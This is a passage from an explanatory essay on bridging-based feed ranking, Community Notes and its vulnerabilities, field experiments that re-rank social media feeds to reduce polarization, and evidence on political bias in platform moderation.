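Laprevotte, citing the Oversight Board's March 2026 assessment, reports that Meta published only 6% of proposed notes and that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand abroad. Meta's code is not public, so outsiders can't investigate the causes as they can on X.

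### How bridging can bury controversial topics

Some subjects will get less approval from both sides than others, even if enough people rate every item. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied this in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, using 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They found that a simple form of bridging could raise the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but could also push down links about controversial topics.

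An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a local feed ranks each post by its approval among supporters or opponents of the shelter, whichever is lower:

| Post | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Lower of the two | Average for the topic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a lost dog, now found | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Fair summary of the shelter plan | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
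| Insult aimed at the shelter's opponents | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The dog post ranks first. If there were enough posts like that, residents would never see the summary, even though it is unusually good for its subject. Milli and colleagues suggest that bridging may need to take topics into account. One way to do this is to compare each post with others on the same topic, as in the last column, which puts the summary first and leaves the insult at the bottom.

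Someone would still have to define the topics and decide how much space each deserves. A platform whose users want less politics may prefer the simple version. But it should not then claim that its feed helps people discuss their differences, because the feed mostly shows them things they agree on.

Community Notes has a similar pattern. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes into topics by keyword and found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Readers therefore get the least help on the subjects people disagree about most. This doesn't prove that X treats notes on those subjects unfairly, since the notes may be worse on average.

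The rules for AI writers could widen this gap. X calculates a writer's success rate by subtracting notes rated unhelpful from those rated helpful and dividing by the total. A writer with a 10% success rate may submit 50 notes a day, while one with 20% may submit 500. A developer who wants a large quota therefore has a good reason to build an AI system that writes about cryptocurrency scams and avoids immigration.

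### More than one kind of disagreement

X's core model represents each rater's viewpoint with a single number, which usually corresponds to a position between left and right. But people who vote the same way can disagree about whether to trust health agencies, official statistics or the mainstream news. To test whether one number is enough, Andreou and Sirivianos refitted X's basic model on 212.9 million ratings, using two viewpoint numbers for each rater and note.

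They also tested the models on ratings left out of the fitting, in a newer and smaller set of X's data. The typical error fell from 0.309 with one viewpoint to 0.290 with two, and a third reduced it only to 0.289. When they shuffled the ratings at random, the second viewpoint did not help, so it seems to capture a real pattern in the ratings. In another test, they estimated people's viewpoints without using notes about COVID or Ukraine, and the second viewpoint still improved predictions of how people would rate notes on those subjects.

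Andreou and Sirivianos call the second axis trust in institutions, mainly because notes about vaccines and Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it. This is plausible but not certain, because the second viewpoint in the COVID and Ukraine test matched this axis only weakly and matched the left–right axis just as well.

X published notes much less often when raters disagreed along the second axis. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, it published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second axis and 11.7% of those with the most. The two-axis model also gave the latter group low helpfulness scores, so those notes would still fail under the current rule. A single-axis model, however, does not show that one group of raters finds them helpful.

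A platform that used both axes would have to choose what counts as bridging. Requiring agreement across both divides would mean fewer notes appear, while accepting agreement across either would let through some that one group strongly rejects. Selvam and colleagues also warn that extra axes may reflect differences in taste, such as style or humour. A note might then fail because people who dislike jokes rated it badly.

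In small language communities, a shortage of raters matters more than the number of axes. Notes in Greek typically receive 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X publishes 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after the adjustment. They recommend recruiting more raters in the languages that Community Notes serves least.

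### Coordinated rating

Because a note needs support from both sides, each side has something close to a veto. A group can block a note just by withholding its own side's approval.

Columbia Journalism Review describes a possible case of this. A note about a false claim concerning Jacqueline Kennedy earned "helpful" status after about three hours. A Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked them to rate the note as not helpful, and about 24 hours later the note lost its status. Journalism researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another. Notes also lose their status through ordinary ratings, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the campaign worked.

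*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which a coordinated group could keep helpful notes with a particular leaning from being published without affecting the others. According to Laprevotte, 5% to 20% of raters would be enough. The platform might notice the drop in those notes, but it would still have to tell manipulation from a real change in opinion.

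Publishing a bad note is harder, because the accounts in a coordinated group have to appear to hold opposing views. Selvam and colleagues showed that this is possible in principle, since an account's viewpoint depends entirely on its rating history. In their simulations, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-average helpfulness over the publication threshold. They tested the core formula without X's other safeguards, which include a search for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, so the real system should be harder to manipulate.

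X has since added a check that uses ratings from contributors it selects at random. If a note's score among these contributors differs too much from its score among all raters, X doesn't publish the note. A coordinated group can't choose who is in the sample, so if X invited 1% of contributors to rate each note, the group would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample.

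A defence against one kind of manipulation can make another kind easier. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under the existing system, but only 5.6% if X added the rule based on earlier notes. With that rule, however, five accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%. A platform therefore has to decide whether suppressing good notes is worse than publishing bad ones.

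### True notes that one side rejects

The formula has no term for accuracy, so a correct note that one side rejects gets the same helpfulness of 0.1 as a partisan slogan. Note A in the worked example might be such a note. A false note that both sides find plausible could also pass. The rule about surprising "incorrect" tags can block some false notes, but it doesn't help true notes get published.

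The high accuracy of the published vaccine notes is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many accurate notes raters blocked. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published only 9% of the notes about COVID and vaccines. A missing note may also do harm. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings look more accurate. If readers get used to seeing notes on false posts, they may trust a false post more when it lacks a note because the two sides could not agree on one.

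One possible remedy is to ask a better sample of people. Laprevotte cites research in which small, politically balanced crowds matched the accuracy of professional fact-checkers. Those crowds judged what they were given, while Community Notes contributors mostly choose what to rate, and many will choose the subjects they feel most strongly about. X already collects ratings from randomly selected contributors, so it could give those ratings more influence. This would not help if most people on one side believe something false.

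Professional fact-checkers can publish a correction whether or not both sides like it. Their work also supports Community Notes. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that notes about known misinformation are twice as likely to link to fact-checking sources as other notes. A platform that ends its fact-checking programme because it has Community Notes may therefore weaken the notes.

A platform could also show a well-sourced note that failed the bridging test and label it as disputed among raters. Readers would then at least see the evidence. But someone would have to judge which notes are well sourced, and the side that rejected the note would probably reject that judgment too.

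## Field experiments with re-ranked feeds

Supporters of bridging-based ranking expect it to improve how political opponents see each other. Testing this requires changing some users' feeds and comparing those users with others whose feeds stayed the same. Platforms routinely run such comparisons but rarely publish them, so outside researchers have found two ways to change a feed without the company's help.

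### How outsiders change a feed

One way to re-rank a feed is with a browser extension, a small program that participants add to Chrome or another browser. When someone opens X, the site sends the browser a batch of posts. The extension intercepts the batch and sends the text to the researchers' server, where a model scores each post. The server then reorders the posts, and in some experiments also removes posts or adds others. The extension passes the new list to the page, and the participant sees what looks like an ordinary feed.

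Sending posts out to be re-ranked slows the site, which could annoy people regardless of which posts they saw. In the largest experiment so far, the control group's posts were therefore also sent out and came back in their original order after the same half-second delay.

A browser extension can't change the feed in a phone app. Martin Saveski, who helped build one of these tools, told Makin, a science journalist, that a version for apps would be "technically more difficult" but that the team was looking into it.

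The other way is to use a platform that lets outsiders write their own ranking algorithms. Bluesky publishes every public post as it appears and allows any developer to build a custom feed, which users can choose as their default. Researchers control the whole process, including which posts can appear in the feed. But Bluesky is much smaller than Facebook or X, and its users lean left.

### Tests on mock pages

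Before anyone re-ranked real political feeds this way, researchers tried similar rankings on mock pages. In 2024, Saltz and others showed 460 American news readers comment sections in different orders. When constructive or curious comments came first under a political opinion piece, readers found the section more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. The results differed under an article about restaurants. Readers were judging the comments, so we can infer little about how they felt about the other party afterwards.

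Jia and others (2023) proposed "societal objective functions". An objective function is the quantity an algorithm tries to maximise, which for most feeds is predicted engagement. They took a concept that social scientists had already defined and tested, turned the definition into instructions for an LLM, and used the LLM's scores to rank posts. They applied this method to antidemocratic attitudes. Partisans who read a fixed feed with posts expressing these attitudes removed or moved down reported less animosity towards the other party. A fixed feed is easy to control, but participants read it only once, for a researcher, and it doesn't come from accounts they chose to follow.

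### Hostile posts on X

Several of the same researchers then applied the method to people's own feeds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X in the summer before the 2024 US election. *Science* published a later version in 2025.

An LLM picked out the political posts in each participant's feed and checked each one for eight things: partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust, social distance from opponents, and biased evaluation of politicised facts. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. About a third of political posts were hostile, and they made up roughly a tenth of everything participants saw.

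After three days without changes to the feeds, the researchers ran two experiments side by side for a week, each with its own control group. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in an experiment that moved hostile posts far down the feed, and 529 were in one that added more hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Everyone rated the other party on a feeling thermometer before and after.

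| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Posts moved or added per person per day (median) | 22 | 5 |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The opposite results make a fluke less likely, and they are the best evidence in this field that what a feed contains affects how people feel about opponents. The size of the effect is much less certain, since both intervals range from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more when they saw more of them, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

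About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. This makes it less likely that they guessed the purpose of the experiment, which may lead people to give the answers they think the researchers want.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift to about three years of rising animosity in the United States. The comparison is generous, because the national trend has lasted for decades, while participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended. Nobody knows whether the extra warmth lasted through the following week.

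Some of the eight factors are also disputed judgments. "Opposition to bipartisanship" counts against anyone who refuses on principle to compromise, a position that Mouffe and the activist in Young's dialogue consider respectable. The rule that a post needs four of the eight factors protects many such people. But in an exploratory analysis, opposition to bipartisan cooperation was one of three factors that predicted colder feelings towards the other party, along with partisan animosity and biased evaluation of facts. A platform could therefore find that a legitimate kind of political speech is also among the more polarizing.

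### Five rankers on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings at once on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. A panel of academics helped to choose three from entries to a competition. The team added the other two, which were built on Jigsaw's bridging attributes. Jigsaw partly funded those two arms, and its staff built the classifiers and are among the paper's authors.

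The two Jigsaw-based rankers reordered posts and comments without adding or removing any. One used the average of six bridging attributes. The team dropped the seventh, nuance, after finding that its classifier mostly responded to the length of a comment, the same trap that caught the early models of constructiveness. The other ranker subtracted two kinds of negative score:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive persuasion − ½ × toxicity

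"Divisive persuasion" is shorthand for the average of the scores for fearmongering and stereotyping, and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The overall toxicity score is the average of the scores for toxicity, insult, threat and identity attack.

Subtracting half of the divisive persuasion and toxicity scores from the bridging score can reverse the order of two comments. In an invented example, the classifiers give the furious complaint about the Tuesday hearing 0.40 for bridging, because it contains a reason, 0.20 for divisive persuasion and 0.60 for toxicity. They give the polite slur 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10. The complaint ranks first on bridging alone. After the subtraction, the complaint scores 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.30 = 0 and the slur scores 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the slur ranks first.

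The other three rankers brought in new posts:

- **Challenging stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that GPT-4o had judged ideologically surprising, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- **Diverse approval** replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that GPT-4o-mini predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
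- **Added news** inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to the topics each person usually saw, up to 15% of the feed.

The researchers had to contact more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who kept the extension for at least a week and completed a survey. They surveyed participants at sign-up, just before the November election, and just before the January inauguration. To estimate the effect, they compared the change in each treated group with the change in the control group over the same period. For example, if the gap in warmth towards the two parties fell from 41 to 38.5 degrees in a treated group and from 41 to 40 in the control group, the estimated effect would be −1.5 degrees. This method removes the influence of events that affected everyone, which is essential during an election.

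The table shows the results for each ranker. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ, and a negative number for experience means it got worse. Time is in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that large less than 5% of the time.

| Ranker | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
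|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Promote bridging, demote toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five, polarization fell by a statistically significant 0.027 standard deviations. The polarization index combines the feeling thermometer with a question about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40. That figure gets most of the attention, but it is not statistically significant by the usual standard, since the 95% interval for the change runs from roughly −3.0 to +0.1 degrees.

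A shift of 1.5 degrees is small compared with the differences between people. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated person would have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen untreated person about 51% of the time, instead of 50%.

Stray and colleagues describe their result of 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees on X. But Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees also include a cooling towards people's own party. The two shifts were about equal, and neither was significant by itself, so the comparable figure is probably below one degree. The smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean that the rankers were worse, because participants spent an average of only eight or nine minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, against 44 minutes on X in the earlier experiment. They presumably did the rest of their scrolling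 on phones, where their feeds weren't re-ranked.

### What the arms can and cannot tell apart

Promoting bridging posts did not significantly affect polarization, but promoting them and demoting toxic posts did. The data don't show that the demotion caused this difference, because the two estimates are too close together. They differ by 0.027, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors and group sizes puts the standard error of that difference at about 0.02. A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, and this one is about 1.3 times.

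Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two arms, but suggest that demoting some content may be an important part of a ranking that reduces polarization. That is a reasonable guess to test in the next experiment, though the added-news ranker had the same effect without demoting anything.

The diverse-approval ranker deserves more attention because it comes closest to bridging-based ranking as its supporters describe it. It had the smallest estimated effect on polarization and was the only ranker that reduced time on X. These results are discouraging for bridging-based ranking, but the experiment was a weak test of it because the researchers used an LLM to predict approval and did not systematically check its predictions against real Republicans and Democrats. The ranker also picked replacements mainly from news media, civil-society groups and politicians, so participants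 saw institutional posts instead of political posts from people they followed.

The evidence may also come disproportionately from X. Among participants who had not used X before the experiment, polarization fell by an estimated 0.015, with a standard error of 0.016. The true effect on them could be zero or the same as the effect on everyone else.

### What did not improve

The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy towards the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. The lack of effect on news knowledge is surprising, since one ranker was designed to show people more news. General trust in other people rose slightly.

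Participants also reported worse experiences online. The researchers asked whether they had recently had a meaningful connection on each site, learned something useful, experienced something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations. The evidence for this effect is stronger than the evidence for lower polarization, at about 3.2 standard errors from zero compared with 2.25. The team had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for testing all ten would require about 2.8 standard errors, which the worse experience would pass and the lower polarization would not. Statisticians disagree about when such a correction is necessary, but anyone who accepts that polarization fell should also accept that participants' experiences got worse.

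Most of the decline came from the added-news and challenging-stereotypes rankers. Both showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow, and bad news or an unwelcome opinion can be unpleasant even when it does some good. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's site, adds that the team never had a proper round of user testing. A company would have one, so a polished version might annoy people less.

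The sample limits how widely these findings apply. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, though the effect on polarization was almost the same for Democrats and everyone else. All participants did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although dropout rates were similar across groups.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

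*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, published in Nature in 2026, describes an experiment that needed no browser extension. Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and gave each one of three custom feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", also started from predicted engagement, but for political posts it subtracted points for toxicity, added points for constructiveness, and penalised anyone who posted more than five times in 24 hours. Of the 2,000 recruits, 1,475 completed the study.

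According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed on Bluesky contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Users of the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed.

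The diversified feed contained slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, both before and after the election, even though its formula rewarded them. The researchers had expected the opposite because of a pilot in which 2% of the top 250 posts in the diversified feed were constructive, compared with 0.9% in the engagement feed, a difference of about three posts.

When a referee asked for an explanation, Brady and colleagues found two. About a tenth of the posts that Jigsaw's classifier labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, such as an argument for a policy that condemns the people blocking it. The engagement feed promoted these posts for their outrage, which raised the feed's constructiveness score. The penalty for frequent posting also affected people who write long, reasoned political threads. In their pilot, the researchers had concluded that toxicity and constructiveness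 practically never occur together. But outrage is not the same as toxicity, and a designer who treats all angry posts as unreasonable will lose some constructive ones.

Brady and colleagues also asked participants how acceptable they thought other Bluesky users found toxic political posts. They expected the engagement feed to raise these estimates, but its users' estimates were about five points lower, on a 100-point scale, than those of chronological feed users. The university's press release quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, but the figures in the supplement suggest the opposite. Perhaps people who see a lot of abuse also see many objections to it.

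The experiment provides less evidence about affective polarization. Referees warned at the planning stage that the sample was too small to detect a change in partisan animosity, and the researchers changed it from a main outcome to an exploratory one.

### The price in engagement

If kinder feeds drove users away, few companies would adopt them. All three teams report that this need not happen, but their evidence varies in strength.

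Stray and colleagues report in their abstract that active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Relative to average use in the sample, that is about 7% less time on Facebook and 11% more on X. They conclude that a company's current algorithm may not be on the "Pareto frontier", the set of designs that can't be made better for society without being made worse for business. X's algorithm could apparently have been made better for both.

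These pooled figures, however, are almost identical, to the third decimal place, to those the paper gives elsewhere for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone. A plain average of the five rankers gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X, and falls of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 minutes on Reddit. The abstract may therefore report results for only two rankers, although it appears to cover all five. If so, the rise on X would still be real for the ranker that demoted toxic posts, but the result for "prosocial" ranking in general would be weaker.

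The team says it doesn't know why X differs from the other sites. The extension could not track phone use, so some of the extra time on X may have replaced time in the phone app.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in sessions, time spent, likes or reposts, but they are too confident in inferring that any effect would be small. When the extension demoted hostile posts, participants reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group. The difference could easily be chance in a sample of this size, but if it were real, reposting would have fallen by more than a third, which would worry a social media company.

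On Bluesky, users of the diversified feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than users of the engagement feed, and their posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. But for most types of content, Brady and colleagues could rule out only falls in engagement of more than about 50–70% and rises of more than about 100–175%, whereas a company would want to know about changes a hundred times smaller.

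The experiments are evidence against the claim that a less hostile feed must drive users off a platform. They don't show that platforms would lose nothing by adopting one, and none of them measured revenue. Jason Burton, who ran a separate experiment on alternatives to engagement ranking, argues in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* that companies may hesitate if a new algorithm threatens their business and that regulation may be necessary.

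### Why Meta's experiments found nothing

The best-known earlier experiments, by contrast, found that changing feeds had no detectable effect on affective polarization. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of large groups of Facebook and Instagram users. In separate experiments, they showed posts in chronological order, reduced reshared posts, or showed less from like-minded sources.

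The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks the most likely explanation is that Meta's experiments tested different things. A chronological feed changes almost everything people see, for better and worse. Cutting posts from like-minded sources removes harmless posts, such as a friend's holiday photos, along with hostile ones. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the hostile posts specifically. A 2026 study in Nature that switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds fits this explanation, since it also found no change in affective polarization.

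The effects may also be too small for most studies to detect. One of Brady's referees pointed out that effects on attitudes in this field are usually far below 0.1 standard deviations. The referee cited one of the larger effects, from a 2021 experiment by Levy with 17,635 people. Asking Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side reduced polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, or roughly one degree. On this view, Meta's null results and the new positive ones differ less than they seem to.

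Social media plays a modest role in both explanations. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists the belief that social media is a primary cause of polarization as one of three common misperceptions. Budak also co-wrote the Prosocial Ranking Challenge paper. The two papers are compatible because a feed can be a minor cause of polarization and still be one of the few causes that somebody can change for millions of people in an afternoon.

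Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because it would reach phones, people who feel less hostile would share less hostile material, and politicians and journalists would adapt to what ranks well. All of this is plausible, but no experiment on scattered individuals can test it. The effect could also shrink if writers learn to game the scores. In a review they cite, one-off exercises for reducing polarization, such as a quiz or a conversation, narrowed the thermometer gap by an average of 5.4 degrees. Those effects tend to fade, but a platform can keep a ranking in place indefinitely.

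### Is less affective polarization the right aim?

This work assumes that it is good for people to feel warmer towards the other party, or at least less cold relative to their own. Stray and colleagues give the standard reasons, citing research that links affective polarization to political intolerance, lower social trust, belief in misinformation, weaker support for democratic norms, and difficulty in governing and compromising. They also say it can lead to political violence.

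They acknowledge in a footnote that other scholars find limited evidence for the most serious of these links. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) argue that affective polarization may not undermine democratic norms or accountability. If they are right, a platform could make its users like each other more without affecting democracy.

The experiment on three platforms can't settle whether reducing polarization also reduces support for partisan violence. Polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations and the experiment found no fall in support for violence, as the sceptics would expect. But the standard error for support for violence was 0.018, so the experiment would more often than not have missed a fall as large as the one in polarization.

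The measured gap between people's ratings of the two parties also shrinks when they cool towards their own. If someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 25 lowers the 80 to 60, the gap falls from 55 to 35. They then count as much less polarized, although they dislike the other party as much as before. About half of the change in the three-platform experiment came from lower ratings of people's own party. Some would welcome a little distance from one's own party, but this is not what most people imagine when they read that a feed has reduced polarization. Piccardi and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring only warmth towards the other party.

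Hostility can also be a reasonable response to what a party does. Someone who learns that a party plans to take away their right to vote should probably feel colder towards it, and a feeling thermometer can't separate that judgment from prejudice. This is another form of Young's objection to calmness, since a ranking that demotes moral outrage will demote some that is justified.

Stray and colleagues anticipate some of this. They say they want to turn destructive conflict into constructive conflict, not eliminate conflict or enforce consensus, and they cite the same agonistic tradition as Mouffe. But Mouffe only requires adversaries to accept each other's right to take part, not to like each other. A better test of a feed would therefore measure whether people think their opponents should be allowed to vote, speak, protest and take office when they win. Support for partisan violence is closer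 to that measure than warmth is, and it did not change.

Even people who accept the aim may not want a company to pursue it. The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part in research, though the researchers did not tell them exactly how their feeds would change. A platform that adopted the same ranking would be changing the political feelings of millions of people who had agreed only to its terms of service. Piccardi and colleagues also found that just a handful of extra posts a day made people colder towards their opponents. A company could therefore use ranking to increase hostility as well as reduce it, or to influence only one party's supporters.

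Defenders of re-ranking usually reply that a platform has to put posts in some order, and every order has effects. Engagement ranking already influences how people see their opponents, as the Bluesky experiment indicates, and nobody consented to that either. This is a strong argument against the view that present feeds are neutral, but it doesn't establish that a company should try to change users' political feelings. A platform could instead demote threats and abuse because they are threats and abuse, and it could defend that policy to users without a theory of how they ought to feel about Republicans or Democrats.

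Letting people choose their feeds would answer much of the objection about consent. Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will offer such feeds to users of Bluesky and related apps. But their experiment assigned feeds at random, and its results may not apply to people who choose a feed that is fairer to the other side, because those people may not have been very hostile to begin with.

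## Does AI moderation favour a political side?

A company that can use its feed to change how people feel about a party could also treat the parties' supporters differently. People on both sides of US politics say platforms already do this. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission asked the public for examples of "technology platform censorship". *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?* (Macpherson, 2025) links the request to claims by Trump administration officials that a "censorship cartel" suppresses Americans' political speech. On the left, Jacobin's *Why Is X Showing Me Ben Shapiro Posts?* (2024) says Twitter's algorithm "has been slanted against the Left for years".

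A complaint of political skew can mean that a system flags one side's posts more often, that it *wrongly* flags them more often, or that the rule disadvantages one side even when the system applies it perfectly. A higher flag rate for one side proves neither wrongful flagging nor a slanted rule, though people often treat it as proof of one or the other.

### Why unequal flags don't prove bias

A filter flags some posts that break the rule and some that don't:

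flag rate = (share of posts that break the rule × share of these it catches) + (share that don't × share of these it wrongly flags)

The table shows two invented scenarios in which the filter always catches 90% of violations.

| Scenario | Posts that break the rule | Harmless posts flagged | Flag rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different behaviour: side A | 4% | 1% | 3.60% + 0.96% = 4.56% | 79% |
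| Different behaviour: side B | 2% | 1% | 1.80% + 0.98% = 2.78% | 65% |
| Different errors: side A | 2% | 3% | 1.80% + 2.94% = 4.74% | 38% |
| Different errors: side B | 2% | 1% | 1.80% + 0.98% = 2.78% | 65% |

Two scenarios can produce the same flag rates. In the first, the filter has the same error rates for everyone, and side A breaks the rule more often. In the second, both sides behave equally well, but the filter is three times as likely to flag a harmless post from side A as one from side B.

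Checking whether the flags are right helps, but it can also mislead. When the sides differ only in behaviour, 35% of the flags on side B's posts are wrong, compared with 21% of those on side A's. Side B's share is higher because it commits fewer violations for the filter to catch, though side B might accuse the filter of carelessness. A fair comparison needs the share of each side's harmless posts that the filter flags and the share of each side's violations that it misses.

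*Beyond Hate* (2026) subtracts the false positive rate from the false negative rate to see whether a model tends to miss hateful content or to flag too much. Researchers could do the same for each party, but they should also publish both rates, since 10% − 1% and 20% − 11% both equal 9 percentage points.

None of these rates can show whether a rule is slanted. Twitter restricted posts that misgendered transgender people until April 2023, according to *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026). Many progressives see such posts as abuse, while many conservatives see them as expressing a legitimate belief. A filter that enforced the old rule perfectly would still have removed posts mostly from one side.

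People may disagree less about some rules than they think. *Whose Judgments Count?*, a 2026 paper on whose views shape moderation, cites *Illusory interparty disagreement*, in which Solomon and others conclude that partisans agree on what hate speech to censor but don't know it. The 2026 paper also cites Appel, Pan and Roberts, who argue that partisan conflict over moderation is about more than facts. If so, two people can agree that a post is false and still disagree about whether a platform should remove it.

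### Suspensions after the 2020 election

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether users' behaviour could explain a large political gap in Twitter suspensions. The study covered 9,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

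The researchers then examined which news sites these people had linked to in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Because many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, politically balanced groups of ordinary people also rated the sites. By either set of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites, and it still shared far more when the researchers counted only Republicans' ratings.

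This is strong evidence that a politically neutral rule against misinformation would have led to unequal sanctions, but it doesn't show that Twitter was neutral. The links don't show why Twitter suspended any particular account, and the Trump group also contained more accounts that were likely bots. The period included the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, so some suspensions may have had more to do with violence than with false news. A link to an unreliable site can also lead to a true story. David Rand, one of the researchers, limits the claim in MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), saying the argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts.

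The study therefore weakens the common conservative argument that the gap in sanctions comes from political bias. The libertarian magazine Reason contrasts the findings with JD Vance's version of that argument. Vance could still accept the researchers' figures and object that Twitter should not have punished people for misinformation at all.

Mosleh and colleagues found similar links between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets covering 16 countries. The pattern may not apply to every kind of conservative. Macpherson cites a study of politicians in 26 countries in which those from radical-right populist parties spread more misinformation than mainstream politicians.

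Researchers can also look for bias by comparing similar posts. In a 2020 study that Macpherson describes, YouTube was more likely to moderate comments under right-leaning videos. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared videos with similar levels of misinformation, extreme content and negative reactions. This is good evidence against uneven enforcement. But the study used fact-checks to identify misinformation, so it doesn't test whether the fact-checkers' standards are slanted.

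Comparing identical posts avoids part of this problem. After the 2020 vote, Donald Trump tweeted that his opponents were trying to "STEAL the Election". Twitter put a warning on the tweet, and supporters reposted it word for word. *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election* shows that Twitter labelled some of the copies but not others. All of the copies supported Trump, so the inconsistency was not a difference in how Twitter treated the two parties. But a supporter who saw a label on her own copy, and none on a Democrat's exaggeration, could easily have thought Twitter was biased.

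### Whose posts receive Community Notes?

Community Notes offers another way to test whether left-leaning fact-checkers are responsible for the gap, because X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analysed 218,382 English-language notes that contributors proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They estimated each poster's party from the accounts that person followed, using an LLM to help in unclear cases.

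| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of all helpful notes | 70% | 30% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. The imbalance grew when notes needed agreement across the political divide, whereas it should have shrunk if Democrats had simply proposed more notes about their opponents. The gap was largest for health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the posts with helpful notes, and smallest for the economy, at 64%.

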